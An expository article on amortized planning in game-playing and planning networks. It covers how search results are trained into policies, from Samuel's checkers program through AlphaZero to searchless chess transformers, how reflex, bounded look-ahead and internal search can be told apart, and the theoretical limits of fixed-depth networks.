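# Amortized planning: between explicit search and learned reflexes

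## What amortized planning is and what it stands between

In amortized planning, a system does most of its planning during training, then chooses actions with little computation and little or no further planning. To amortize a cost is to spread it out. Here, the long computation that works out the consequences of actions in training is spread over the many later choices that use its results. Machine learning researchers use the idea to explain why some neural networks make good long-term choices with no planning program running alongside them.

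Chess gives the clearest case. Strong chess programs have nearly always chosen moves by first trying out sequences of moves and replies. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a network trained to play without this search. The system runs the network once for each legal move and reached a rating of 2895 against humans in fast games on the website Lichess, which the paper counts as grandmaster level. The network in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero needs only one run per position, and *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) puts it above 2600 on the same site. "Grandmaster" may be too strong a word. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) avoids it because the ratings come from online blitz and matches between engines, and nobody has tested these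 networks at the slow time controls of classical chess. Even master strength is puzzling, since a chess move is often good because of what happens several moves later, and a single run of a network offers little opportunity to work that out.

### Policy, value, search, look-ahead and reflex

A policy is a rule that maps a situation to an action, or to probabilities over actions. In modern systems the rule is usually a neural network. A value is an estimate of how well things will turn out from a given situation (a state-value) or after a given action (an action-value). An agent can also derive a policy from values by scoring the available actions and taking the best one.

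Search means generating several possible futures, evaluating them and comparing them before acting. In explicit search, a separate program does this by calling the network. Leela normally plays this way, using Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible continuations and explores mostly the branches that have looked best so far. Searchless play uses the network's output directly, without a tree, though some versions still score every legal move once.

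A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output. It has a fixed number of sequential layers, 15 in the Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied, however difficult the position is. An explicit search can run longer on hard positions. Fixed depth alone does not rule out search inside the network. In a full internal search, the network would use its activations, the numbers its layers compute and pass on, to generate, evaluate and compare several lines of play, and it would do more of this for harder positions.

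Look-ahead requires less. A system looks ahead if it computes features of specific future steps and uses them to choose its present action, even if it considers only one sequence of steps. In one of the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues use, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. This sequence is three plies long, where a ply is one move by one player. A network would be looking ahead if it computed something about the rook's arrival on h4 and preferred the knight move because of it.

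A reflex is a learned response to features of the present situation, made without computing anything about specific future steps. Jenner and colleagues give the example of a network that plays knight forks (a knight attacking two pieces at once) purely in response to the pattern on the board. A reflex and a look-ahead mechanism can choose the same move in the same position, so an observer cannot tell from the move alone which of them produced it.

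### The formal definition

Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, gives the idea a general form. Let x be a context, y a possible answer, and f(y; x) the cost of giving that answer in that context. The task is to find

y⋆(x) ∈ argmin over y of f(y; x),

which is to say an answer with the lowest cost for the x at hand. An ordinary solver does this afresh for every x. It typically tries an answer, improves it step by step and stops when it can do no better, and its work on one x does nothing for the next. An amortized method fits a model ŷ(x; θ) instead. Training adjusts the parameters θ until ŷ(x; θ) lies close to y⋆(x) across the contexts that are likely to come up, and after that a new x costs one evaluation of the model. (The AI researcher Beren Millidge draws the same line between "direct" and "amortized" optimization.) The saving can be very large. In one of Amos's examples,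 a batch of 1,024 inference problems on images of handwritten digits, the model took 0.4 milliseconds, and solving the problems from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds.

In planning, x is the situation, y is the action and f is the negative of the action-value, so the best action has the lowest cost. A policy is then an amortized solver. Amos assumes continuous answers, such as the torques on a robot's joints. Chess moves are discrete, but the probabilities a policy assigns to them are continuous, so the formulation still applies.

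The definition includes a probability distribution over contexts, p(x). A model with a small average error over p(x) may still fail badly on contexts that are rare or missing under p(x). Amos expects such models to do best when the solutions are predictable and the range of contexts is not too large.

The definition is also broad. Training can push the model towards known solutions by minimising the average of ‖ŷ(x; θ) − y⋆(x)‖², or it can minimise the average objective value f(ŷ(x; θ); x) directly, without using known solutions. In planning, an example of the first method is training a policy to copy the moves of a search program. Reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its policy to the rewards that its own actions bring, is closer to the second and need not involve a planner. Nearly every learned policy therefore counts as amortized in Amos's sense, and we can infer little from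 the label alone about what the policy computes when it runs.

Amos distinguishes models by what they do at run time. A fully amortized model maps x straight to an answer without using f. A semi-amortized model also uses f, usually over several rounds, for instance by starting from a learned guess and improving it. Amortization in the formal sense can therefore include some fresh problem-solving at run time.

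The word "amortized" came into this field from research on probabilistic inference, the task of estimating how likely various hidden causes are, given some evidence. Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013), in *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, used it for algorithms that do heavy computation in advance so that they can answer a wide range of later queries fast. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, then applied it to people. They observed that most inference algorithms are memoryless, so they repeat all the work when given the same question again. They asked 146 people to judge whether officers in a small military hierarchy would defect, where an officer was more likely to defect if his superior did. Answering one question was a step in answering a harder one. When people saw the easy question first, their answers to the hard question correlated weakly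 (0.28) with what their earlier answers implied, and no such correlation appeared when they saw the hard question first. In a second experiment, people also answered the hard question faster when the easy one had come before it. Gershman and Goodman had in mind a mixture, in which people reuse a stored partial answer and do some new computation to complete it.

### Eight payoffs and three agents

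A small decision tree shows how the options differ. An agent chooses left (L) or right (R) three times, then receives a payoff that depends on the path.

| Path | LLL | LLR | LRL | LRR | RLL | RLR | RRL | RRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 9 | 2 | 6 |

A searcher examines all 14 nodes below the root: 2 after the first choice, 4 after the second and 8 endpoints. It then works backwards from the endpoints. The best payoff within reach is 5 after LL, 4 after LR, 9 after RL and 6 after RR, so going left at the start is worth 5 and going right is worth 9. The searcher goes right, left, right and collects 9.

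A reflex agent stores one action for each of the seven points where it might have to choose. At the start it looks up the stored action, "right", and goes right. It looks up two more actions on the way and collects the same 9, without using any payoffs to choose.

The middle agent stores values instead of actions. At the start it looks one step ahead, finds the stored values 5 and 9, and goes right. It then compares 9 with 6 and goes left. At the last choice the nodes ahead are endpoints, so it compares their actual payoffs, 1 and 9.

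One backward pass over the 14 nodes fills in the stored entries for either the reflex agent or the middle agent. If each node examined and each entry read counts as one unit of work, the searcher does 14n units over n games, assuming it searches once per game and sticks to its plan. The reflex agent does 14 + 3n and the middle agent 14 + 6n. Both do more work than the searcher over a single game, but less over two or more.

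The advantage grows quickly with depth. With 20 choices in a row, a full search covers about 2.1 million nodes, while the middle agent still reads only 40 entries per game. But the table also grows, and the reflex agent would need more than a million stored actions. No table could hold chess, where three plies at roughly 30 legal moves each already lead to about 28,000 nodes. Ruoss and colleagues point out that virtually every new game contains many positions absent from the training data. A chess network must therefore hold a function that is more compact than a list of answers and also works for positions nobody searched. It is an open question what such a function computes to choose a move.

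All three agents collect the 9, so an observer who only watched them play could not tell them apart. Changing a payoff would reveal how they differ. Suppose RLR drops from 9 to 0 after the agents have stored their entries. The searcher now finds RRR and collects 6. The reflex agent still plays RLR and collects 0. The middle agent's old values still lead it right and then left, but at the last choice it sees the true payoffs, 1 and 0, and takes the 1.

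Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati (2019), in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*, study this compromise in animals and people under the name "plan-until-habit". Their agent simulates a few steps and then falls back on stored values. If it simulates two steps, it values a line of action at

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²V(s′),

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards it foresees, s′ is the situation it expects to reach, V is the stored value and γ, a number below 1, discounts later rewards. If the stored value has variance σ², it contributes γ⁴σ² to the uncertainty of the total. One more simulated step cuts that to γ⁶σ², at the price of more time. The agent keeps expanding a line only while the better choice it can expect is worth the delay. In the eight-payoff tree, where there is no discounting and no reward before the end, one simulated step gives the middle agent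 and three give the searcher.

Search can also use stored values and help update them. *Combining Q-Learning and Search with Amortized Value Estimates* (2019) describes a method in which a network learns from the value estimates of past searches and then guides the next one. This can work well even with a very small search budget.

By a strict reading of the definitions, comparing two stored values is a one-step search. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, describe scoring every legal move as "emulating a search of depth 1", although chess researchers usually class it as searchless. The extra step adds some strength. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, rated one network at 2374 when it played its policy's top move and at 2466 when it scored each legal move, each with a margin of error of about 36 points. Scoring each move took about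 twenty times the computation and relied on an outside program to list the moves. The harder question about trained networks is whether they look ahead within a single forward pass, without a program listing moves for them.

The searcher and the reflex agent have counterparts in an older debate about robots. The deliberative camp holds that a robot should sense the world, update an internal model, plan with that model and then act. The reactive camp holds that good behaviour can come from many direct links between sensing and acting, with no central model or plan. Rodney Brooks and colleagues introduced the best-known reactive architecture in 1986.

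### Three separable claims

To say that a network is an amortized planner of the middle kind is to make three claims about it:

- The training claim: training has already paid for the planning, so the network's parameters hold results that a planner would otherwise have to compute.
- The look-ahead claim: when the network runs, it still computes features of specific future steps and uses them to choose.
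- The bound claim: this look-ahead is bounded and partial. It reaches a limited number of steps along few lines, and it operates in some situations and not in others.

A system can satisfy some of these claims without satisfying the others. The reflex agent in the tree satisfies the training claim but has no look-ahead. The searcher looks at every future and has learned nothing. A simple chess program that tries each move and reply and then counts the pieces has bounded look-ahead but no training, since a person set the value of each piece. The full Leela engine combines trained networks with look-ahead, but it fails the bound claim because its look-ahead keeps deepening as long as the clock allows.

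The training claim and the look-ahead claim also need different evidence. For some networks, the training history is enough to settle the training claim. Ruoss and colleagues took their training labels from Stockfish, a search-based engine, and the labelling would have taken about 8,864 days on a single processor. But we can't tell from that history what the network does during a game. To test the look-ahead claim, researchers have to examine and alter the network's activations. Jenner and colleagues did this with Leela's network and concluded that it represents future moves and depends on them in certain tactical puzzles. They do not claim that it looks ahead in every position.

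The claim about the bound is the least settled. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that look-ahead in Leela's network can extend to seven moves and that it varies greatly with the position. The variation fits the claim. He also reports evidence that the network considers several lines of play, which would bring it closer to internal search. But considering several lines doesn't necessarily mean comparing them and spending more computation on the harder ones.

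The claim that a network looks ahead has two parts, that it computes future steps and that it acts on them. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, identified thousands of puzzles in which the same Leela network finds the winning move in its middle layers and represents the later moves of the winning line as usual, but plays another move because its last layers favour safer ones. Finding future moves among a network's activations therefore does not by itself show that they determine what it plays.

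## How the results of search are trained into a policy

Three kinds of training can teach a policy to make far-sighted choices. In supervised distillation, a search engine labels a large set of positions and a network learns to predict the labels. In a self-play loop, a network guides a search, learns from what the search finds and then guides the next search. In model-free reinforcement learning, the network learns only from the rewards that follow its own actions, without any search. Distillation and self-play are amortization in the literal sense, because the network reuses the results of earlier searches. The term applies more loosely to model-free learning.

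### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel was already reusing search results in a checkers program in 1959. The reference entry *Samuel's Checkers Player* describes it as the first machine learning system to receive public recognition. The program looked at least three plies ahead, scored the positions it reached with a formula, and worked backwards, assuming each side would choose its best move, to get a backed-up score for the current position.

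The simplest use of these scores was rote learning, as Samuel called it in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*. The program saved each position it met in play, along with the backed-up score. If a later search reached a saved position at the end of its three plies, the program used the stored score instead of the formula. The stored score already came from a three-ply search, so the new score reflected six plies. The program saved the new score too, and a later game could extend it to nine plies.

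Stored wins could leave the program with no reason to make progress. Two kings nearly always beat one, so every move in such an ending led to a stored win. Samuel fixed this by reducing a score slightly each time it moved back one ply, which made near wins worth more than distant ones. He called this a "sense of direction", and several of his early attempts at learning failed because they lacked it. The discount factor γ serves the same purpose in modern reinforcement learning.

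By the time Samuel wrote his paper, the program's memory tape held about 53,000 positions. The program opened well and recognised most won and lost endings many moves in advance, but its middle game had hardly improved. Samuel estimated that the middle game would need at least 20 times as many positions. So he tried a second method, in which the program adjusted the weights in its scoring formula until the score it gave a position directly came closer to the score that look-ahead produced. He noted that a perfect formula would be equivalent to always looking ahead to the end of the game. Researchers now do something close to this, with a neural network in place of the formula.

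### Labels from a search engine

In supervised distillation, the searcher and the learner are separate programs. Ruoss and colleagues took positions from 10 million human games and gave Stockfish 50 milliseconds to evaluate each position and 50 milliseconds for each legal move. They converted its scores into win percentages (a one-pawn lead converts to about 59%) and divided the range from 0 to 100% into 128 bins, so that predicting a value became a classification problem. They then compared three training targets.

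| Target | Label from Stockfish | Loss for one example | How the network picks a move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-value | Win percentage after move a in position s | −Σ q(z) log P(z; s, a) | Scores every legal move and takes the highest expected value |
| State-value | Win percentage in position s | −Σ q(z) log P(z; s) | Scores the position after every legal move and takes the worst one for the opponent |
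| Behavioural cloning | Best move a* in position s | −log P(a*; s) | Takes the most probable move |

Here z indexes the bins, P is the probability the network predicts, and q is the label, spread slightly over neighbouring bins so that a near miss gives a smaller loss than a distant one. All three losses are cross-entropies, which are small when the network puts high probability on the label. The behavioural-cloning loss is 0.69 if the network gives the right move a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the probability is 0.01.

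The targets keep different amounts of what the search found. Action-values keep a number for every legal move, about 29 per position in this dataset. Behavioural cloning keeps only the best move, without recording how much better it was than the others. If two moves tie, Ruoss and colleagues choose one arbitrarily, and the loss then penalizes the other.

None of the three labels contains the line of play behind it. Stockfish may arrive at a value of 96% by following a sacrifice for ten plies, but the network receives only the 96%. Training therefore favours any computation that produces the right label, whether or not it represents the moves in between. The labels also lose some of Samuel's sense of direction. Stockfish reports a forced checkmate as a number of moves, but Ruoss and colleagues map all such cases to 100%, so a mate in two and a mate in nine get the same value.

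A fixed teacher also limits how good the network can become. The network can approach the quality of a 50-millisecond search, but the procedure does not improve the search.

### The self-play loop

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) removed that ceiling with a method called expert iteration. A network called the apprentice plays against itself to produce positions. The expert, a tree search guided by the apprentice, finds good moves in those positions. A new apprentice learns to imitate the expert and then guides the next search. DeepMind independently developed the same idea for Go and then generalised it as AlphaZero, which *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applied to chess, shogi and Go.

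AlphaZero's network has parameters θ and gives two outputs for a position s, a set of move probabilities p and an estimate v of the game's result:

(p, v) = f_θ(s).

To choose a move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search made of many simulations. Each simulation starts at the present position and walks down the tree, taking at every node the move with the highest total of two terms. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer, 2026) the rule is

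Q(s, a) + c · p(a; s) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Q(s, a) is the average value of the simulations that have played move a from position s. N(s) counts visits to the position, N(s, a) counts visits to the move, and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well, and the second favours moves that the network rates highly but that have few visits. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the program passes that value back up the path.

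After the last simulation, the share of visits that each move received becomes the policy target π. The program picks its move according to π and carries on until the game ends with a result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then minimises

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + λ‖θ‖²

over the positions of many such games. The first term pulls the value estimate towards the result. The second pulls the move probabilities towards the visit shares, and the third keeps the parameters small. AlphaZero began with random parameters and took 700,000 training steps of 4,096 positions each, always using the latest network to play the next games.

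Visit shares are a better training target than the search's favourite move alone because they also show how the search ranked the other moves. Suppose a search gives three moves 55%, 42.5% and 2.5% of its visits. One network gives them probabilities of 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05, and another gives them 0.10, 0.05 and 0.85. If only the favourite counts, both networks have a loss of 2.30. With visit shares the losses are 1.41 and 2.54, so training corrects the second network, which favours the bad third move, much more strongly. Anthony and colleagues tested both targets in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The two networks failed to predict the search's move about equally often (47.0% and 47.7% of the time), but the one trained on visit shares was about 50 points stronger on the Elo scale, where the difference between two ratings predicts the expected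 score. The next search also needs sensible probabilities for every move, because it uses them to decide which moves to explore.

### Why each round improves on the last

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) gives a simple example. A network assigns a high probability to a move that wins a pawn. The search finds that the opponent has a dangerous reply, lowers its estimate of the move and visits a safer move more often. Training on those visits makes the network assign the safer move a higher probability before any search, in that position and in similar ones. The next search no longer has to find the dangerous reply and can use its simulations to look further ahead.

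The training data improve along with the network. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) points out that new self-play games are slightly better than those already in the training queue because search chooses the moves. These new games replace the oldest ones in the queue.

In theory this is a form of policy iteration, an old method that alternates between estimating a policy's value and using those estimates to improve it. If the values are exact for the current policy, looking several steps ahead with them gives a policy at least as good in every situation. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) classes expert iteration and AlphaZero as approximate versions. The guarantee doesn't hold for them, because a network's values are never exact and it never copies the search perfectly. According to Anthony and colleagues, progress requires that the search be stronger than the network guiding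 it and that the next network capture a good part of the difference. Both conditions held in their Hex runs, and later apprentices playing without search comfortably beat earlier experts playing with it. AlphaZero's predecessor let a new network take over only after it beat the old one by a margin of 55%. Silver and colleagues dropped this test for AlphaZero, and training still worked.

Braun ran the loop in 2026 on a single machine with eight graphics processors for two and a half days, raising the search from 300 to 800 visits per move as training went on. In one failed experiment, he let a learned controller shift search away from some positions and towards others. For about the same total amount of search, the resulting targets agreed better with very deep searches, but the networks trained on them were roughly 60 to 100 Elo weaker. Braun suggests that the shallow searches mostly repeated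 what the network already preferred, so it learned little from them. If he is right, the network learns mostly from the search's corrections. The version he kept draws 70% of its training examples according to how much the search changed the network's move probabilities.

The value target also has variants. The result of one game is a noisy estimate of the value of a position 40 moves earlier. *Understanding Training against Q as Knowledge Distillation* (Cyanogenoid, 2018), a post by one of Leela's developers, discusses instead training the value output on q, the value the search has accumulated for the position. This is very nearly Samuel's backed-up score. Braun mixes a small amount of q into his target.

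Leela's recent networks combine self-play with distillation. Monroe and colleagues skipped the self-play loop and trained a new network on a fixed set of games that an earlier Leela network had played in 2024, searching 600 nodes per move. The new network learned from the recorded visit counts and results but guided none of the games, so Miłosz and colleagues call the released network a product of supervised distillation. In early trials, students trained on games from quite different kinds of network were almost equally strong. Monroe and colleagues infer that the strength of the searching teacher matters far more than the kind of network it uses.

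### How shallow searches add up

Repeated rounds of training can also teach a policy to act correctly when the goal is much further away than any search looks. For example, suppose an agent in a corridor with a goal at one end steps towards the goal or away from it on each turn. The goal is worth 1, multiplied by 0.9 for each step taken to reach it, and every other square starts with a stored value of 0. In each round, a search looks three steps ahead from every square and evaluates the squares where it stops using the values stored in the previous round. For each starting square, it then stores the best value it found and the first move towards it.

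In round one, search gives the squares one, two and three steps from the goal the values 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729, and finds the correct move from each. Every path searched from the fourth square ends at a value of 0, so the choice of move there is random. In round two, a search from the sixth square reaches the third and multiplies its value of 0.729 by 0.9 three times, which gives 0.53. The fourth, fifth and sixth squares now have the correct move. Round three extends this to the ninth square and round four to the twelfth. With searches of depth d, k rounds make behaviour correct up to k × d steps from the goal.

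The agent no longer needs the search. It follows the stored move on each square and walks 12 steps straight to the goal without looking ahead. No search in training looked more than three steps ahead. So if a system acts correctly 12 steps from its goal, an observer can't conclude that it looks 12 steps ahead, or that any search in its training did.

The arithmetic generalises. Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018), in *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, study decision problems with a discount factor γ. If T is one step of backing up values, v the stored values and v* the true ones, then

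‖v* − Tᵈv‖ ≤ γᵈ ‖v* − v‖,

where the bars denote the largest error over all situations. After k rounds the factor is γ to the power k × d, exactly what k × d rounds of one-step look-ahead would guarantee. Deeper search needs fewer rounds, but *Policy Mirror Descent with Lookahead* (2024) notes that each round then costs more.

The guarantee depends on keeping the values that the search computes. Efroni and colleagues warn against a common shortcut, in which the program uses the search only to pick moves, then updates its values by following those moves for m steps and using the old stored value of the position it reaches. The factor then becomes γᵐ + γᵈ. With γ = 0.9, m = 1 and d = 3, this is 1.63, so errors can grow, and they construct a small problem in which the error reaches this bound. Samuel's program avoided the shortcut by storing the backed-up score, and AlphaZero avoids it by taking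 its value target from the finished game.

Searches of depth one are enough in principle. In a game that lasts at most h plies, Boige and colleagues note, one-step updates of every position give perfect values after at most h rounds. Large games have too many positions for that, so they trained a network on positions from self-play with the target

y(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) − γV(s′)],

where R is the immediate reward and s′ is the position after the move. The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next. In Connect Four and on a small Hex board, where perfect solvers supply the true values, the network's estimates were more accurate than those of an AlphaZero-style system that ran up to 512 simulations per move. Training that never looked beyond a single move had produced good estimates of how whole games end. The strongest results cover small games only, and Boige and colleagues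 have not tried the method on chess or full-size Go.

### When the search withers away

Training visited every square of the corridor, but in a real task a network also has to act in situations that were never searched. *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner, 2026) describes a loop built to test whether a network can do this. The problems come from classical planning, where a program knows the rules and must find a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. In Blocksworld, for example, it rearranges stacks of blocks.

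Their loop uses weighted A*, a search that always expands the most promising option found so far. It ranks options by g(s) + w·Q(s, a), where g(s) is minus the number of steps already taken, Q is the network's estimate of the remaining return at −1 per step, and the weight w is 2. The network then learns from the target

−1 + max over a′ of Q(s′, a′).

If the search has found a complete solution that passes through a given point, and the solution's actual return is higher than the training target for that point, the return replaces the target. A 30-step solution therefore gives the network 30 good training examples.

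The searches shrank during training until, on the training problems, they expanded about as many nodes as the plan had steps, so they tried almost nothing except the plan itself. Aichmüller and colleagues then removed the search and let the network take its top-rated action at each step. After training on Blocksworld problems with fewer than 30 blocks, the network solved every test problem, including some with 488 blocks. The benchmark's longest example solutions have about 100 steps for the training problems and nearly 1,800 for the test problems.

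A network could do this without much foresight, because Blocksworld has a simple general recipe (put the blocks on the table, then build the towers from the bottom up). If the network has learned something like this recipe, it needs to know only which block to move next. Its estimates fit this explanation, since they ranked the actions available in one state well but were poor at comparing states far apart. When the researchers put the search back, with a limited budget, the success rate in Blocksworld fell from 100% to 79%, partly because the search relies on such comparisons and partly because large problems offer so many actions.

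The loop also needs the search to reach the goal at least once. On a sliding puzzle with 24 tiles, the search never reached the goal during training, and the network solved none of the test puzzles.

Chess probably has no recipe as compact as Blocksworld's, so a chess network could be doing some look-ahead when it processes a new position. The corridor example gives no reason to rule this out.

### Learning with no search at all

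In model-free reinforcement learning the system has no program that can try out moves before it makes them. One family of methods learns action-values. After taking action a in situation s, receiving reward r and arriving in s′, Q-learning moves its estimate Q(s, a) towards

r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′).

Another family adjusts the policy directly. REINFORCE, the classic example, raises the probability of each action in proportion to the reward that followed it.

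A Q-learner placed in the corridor wanders at random until it happens to step onto the goal, and then only the last step gains value. The next time it passes that way, the step before gains some too. After enough walks, value has spread along the whole corridor and the agent goes straight to the goal from 12 steps away. The result is the same as in the search example, but nothing in its training generated possible futures and compared them, so the agent has "compressed a search" only in a figurative sense.

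Anthony and colleagues distinguish expert iteration, in which search discovers plans and the network generalises them, from standard deep reinforcement learning, in which the network has to do both. When they trained identical networks from the same starting point in Hex, expert iteration learned stronger policies faster than REINFORCE. On PushWorld, a puzzle about pushing objects into place, Aichmüller and colleagues' network solved 93 of 200 test problems without search, while the better of two model-free methods solved 20. This comparison is less controlled because their training could use the puzzle's rules to search and the model-free methods could not.

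Networks can still develop look-ahead. Sandmann and colleagues include planning in agents that play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, in their list of learned algorithms, and model-free training can produce such agents. Any look-ahead in a model-free agent must have arisen by trial and error, because it helped to earn reward. A network distilled from search isn't shown how to look ahead either, since its labels leave out the lines of play. But those labels are the results of a real search, and computing a few future moves may be a good way to reproduce them. Look-ahead in a model-free agent is therefore stronger evidence of what training can create.

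## What theory predicts and what a fixed network can compute

A trained policy that makes good long-term choices may be working by reflex, by bounded look-ahead or by full internal search. These explanations predict different results in only some tests.

| Test | Reflex | Amortized planning | Full internal search | Where predictions coincide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The position is unfamiliar | Good play if known patterns still apply, errors if they mislead | The same, but it avoids errors that its look-ahead can reach | Good play wherever the search reaches, even against the pattern | Reflex and amortized planning, beyond the look-ahead |
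| A payoff changes | No adjustment without retraining | Adjusts only to changes a few steps away | Adjusts at once to any change the search reaches | Reflex and amortized planning, if the change is distant |
| The rules change | Plays by the old rules | Corrects the next few steps | Plans afresh under the new rules | All three, if the input does not include the new rule |
| The network gets extra computing time | No gain | A small gain that soon stops | A gain, largest on hard positions | All three, if the network cannot use the time |
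| The solution gets longer | Success depends on familiar patterns, whatever the length | Success at any length on familiar problems, only at short lengths on unusual ones | Success up to the depth of the search, with more computation for longer solutions | Amortized planning and search, on unusual problems |
| Researchers read or alter future steps in the activations | No future steps to find, so nothing to alter | Steps along one or a few lines; altering them changes some choices | Steps along several lines; altering them changes choices | Amortized planning and search |
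| Researchers look for alternative lines | None | None, or a few | Several, which the network evaluates and compares | Reflex and amortized planning, if the network follows one line |

The entries for a changed payoff and for alternative lines follow from the eight-payoff tree. A drop in the payoff of RLR, at the end of the usual path, gave the three agents three different results. If LLL instead rises from 3 to 20, the searcher goes left three times and collects 20. The middle agent still finds stored values of 5 and 9 at the start, so it goes right and ends with 9, as the reflex agent does. A changed payoff leads the middle and reflex agents to different results only if the middle agent's look-ahead reaches that payoff from somewhere on the usual path.

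Before its first move, the searcher has computed the payoffs of all eight paths, including the 6 it would get from RRR, and an observer with access to its memory could read them. The middle agent has read one stored value for each first step and has no information about the paths beyond. The reflex agent has read only a single action.

The agents in the tree can see payoffs when they reach the endpoints or search that far, but a chess network's input does not specify that checkmate wins. Even a network that searched internally would therefore still search for checkmate after a researcher changed the aim of the game. Failure to adjust to a new payoff or rule is evidence against internal search only if the network received the change as input.

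Extra time is likewise a fair test only for networks that can use it. A feedforward network runs its layers only once, while a recurrent network, like some that play Sokoban, can keep applying the same layers for longer. *Going in circles is the way forward* (Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte, 2020) describes a recurrent image classifier that ran until its confidence reached a threshold, stopping early on many images and running longer on hard ones. Full internal search should produce the same pattern, but this classifier was not planning, so a gain from extra time is weak evidence of search by itself.

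### Why behaviour alone cannot decide

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could hold an hour-long typed conversation without thinking. English has a finite number of words, so people can type only a finite number of strings of sentences in an hour. An enormous team of programmers lists every string in which one party's replies make sense. When a judge types sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine does the same with the strings that begin with A, B and C, and so on. Block holds that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking before the conversation began.

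Block's machine is the extreme case of amortization, since it stores everything and never looks ahead. Any policy that covers a finite number of situations can be stored the same way, in a table that lists the action for each situation. Chess has finitely many positions, so in principle a table could play the same moves as any given chess program, and no one could tell from any set of games which of the two was playing.

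*Behaviorism and psychologism* replies to Block that the machine's intelligence should be judged by its linguistic behaviour, not by the nature of its processes. That dispute is about the concept of intelligence, but search and look-ahead are kinds of process by definition, so Block's problem remains for them.

A fixed network can also carry out a search. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte explain that a recurrent network that runs for a limited time can be "unrolled" into a feedforward network that computes the same thing, with one copy of its layers for each time step. A search with a fixed limit can be unrolled in a similar way. For the eight-payoff tree, a first layer takes the larger payoff in each pair of endpoints and gets 5, 4, 9 and 6. A second layer reduces these to 5 and 9, and a third picks the 9 and goes right. If the payoffs are part of the input, these three layers respond at once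 to any change in them. However, the unrolled network may be far too large to build, because it needs separate parts for every step.

The same moves could therefore come from a table, an unrolled search or something in between. Size, speed and generalization narrow the possibilities. Block considers the objection that his machine would be impossibly large. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and an hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences, the machine must store some 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than there are particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible for his argument to hold. A real network has to fit in memory, though, and good play in positions that nobody labelled can't come from stored answers. A network that answers after 15 layers also can't have run a long chain of steps that each depend on the one before.

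These facts about size and speed rule out a pure table and a long step-by-step search. They leave open reflexes based on general features, bounded look-ahead, and a compact search that examines lines in parallel. Relying on them also means we are no longer judging by behaviour alone. Block makes this point about a proposal to define intelligence as sensible behaviour that avoids an exponential explosion of search, since that definition already places a condition on internal processing. He adds that the condition is hard to state, because people may only postpone the explosion long enough for practical purposes.

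### What a fixed number of layers rules out

Most of the theory about fixed depth concerns transformers, the type of network behind language models and recent searchless chess players. Each layer of a transformer updates its representation of every part of the input, such as a word or a square of the board, using information from other parts. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in a class called uniform TC⁰ if the precision of its internal numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input length.

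A TC⁰ circuit consists of threshold gates, each of which checks whether at least, or at most, a set number of its inputs are on. The number of gates may grow polynomially with the length of the input, but the number of layers is fixed. Such circuits can solve only problems that split into many small pieces that can be worked on in parallel. Merrill and Sabharwal use the term "parallelism tradeoff" to mean that the parallel design that makes transformers fast to train also keeps their computation shallow.

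Planning in general is outside this class, so no transformer of this kind can solve every planning problem exactly. Unlike the corresponding claims about some other tasks, such as solving systems of linear equations, this claim does not depend on widely believed but unproved assumptions.

Chess and Sokoban are also hard in their general forms. *Computing a Perfect Strategy for n\*n Chess Requires Time Exponential in N* (Fraenkel and Lichtenstein, 1981) shows that chess extended to boards of any size is EXPTIME-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time. *Sokoban is PSPACE-complete* (Culberson, 1997) shows that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, or among the hardest problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input. The proof uses Sokoban puzzles that imitate a computer with limited memory. Each puzzle has a solution exactly when the imitated computer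 halts and accepts its input.

These results describe how the work grows with problem size, so they don't limit play on a fixed 8×8 chessboard. A table of perfect moves for ordinary chess exists in principle, and a large enough fixed network could encode it. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that their limits apply to large enough inputs and that transformers may solve small cases easily. But if researchers keep enlarging Sokoban levels or chessboards, a transformer with a fixed number of layers must eventually make mistakes, however it is trained. The theorems don't give the size at which this happens.

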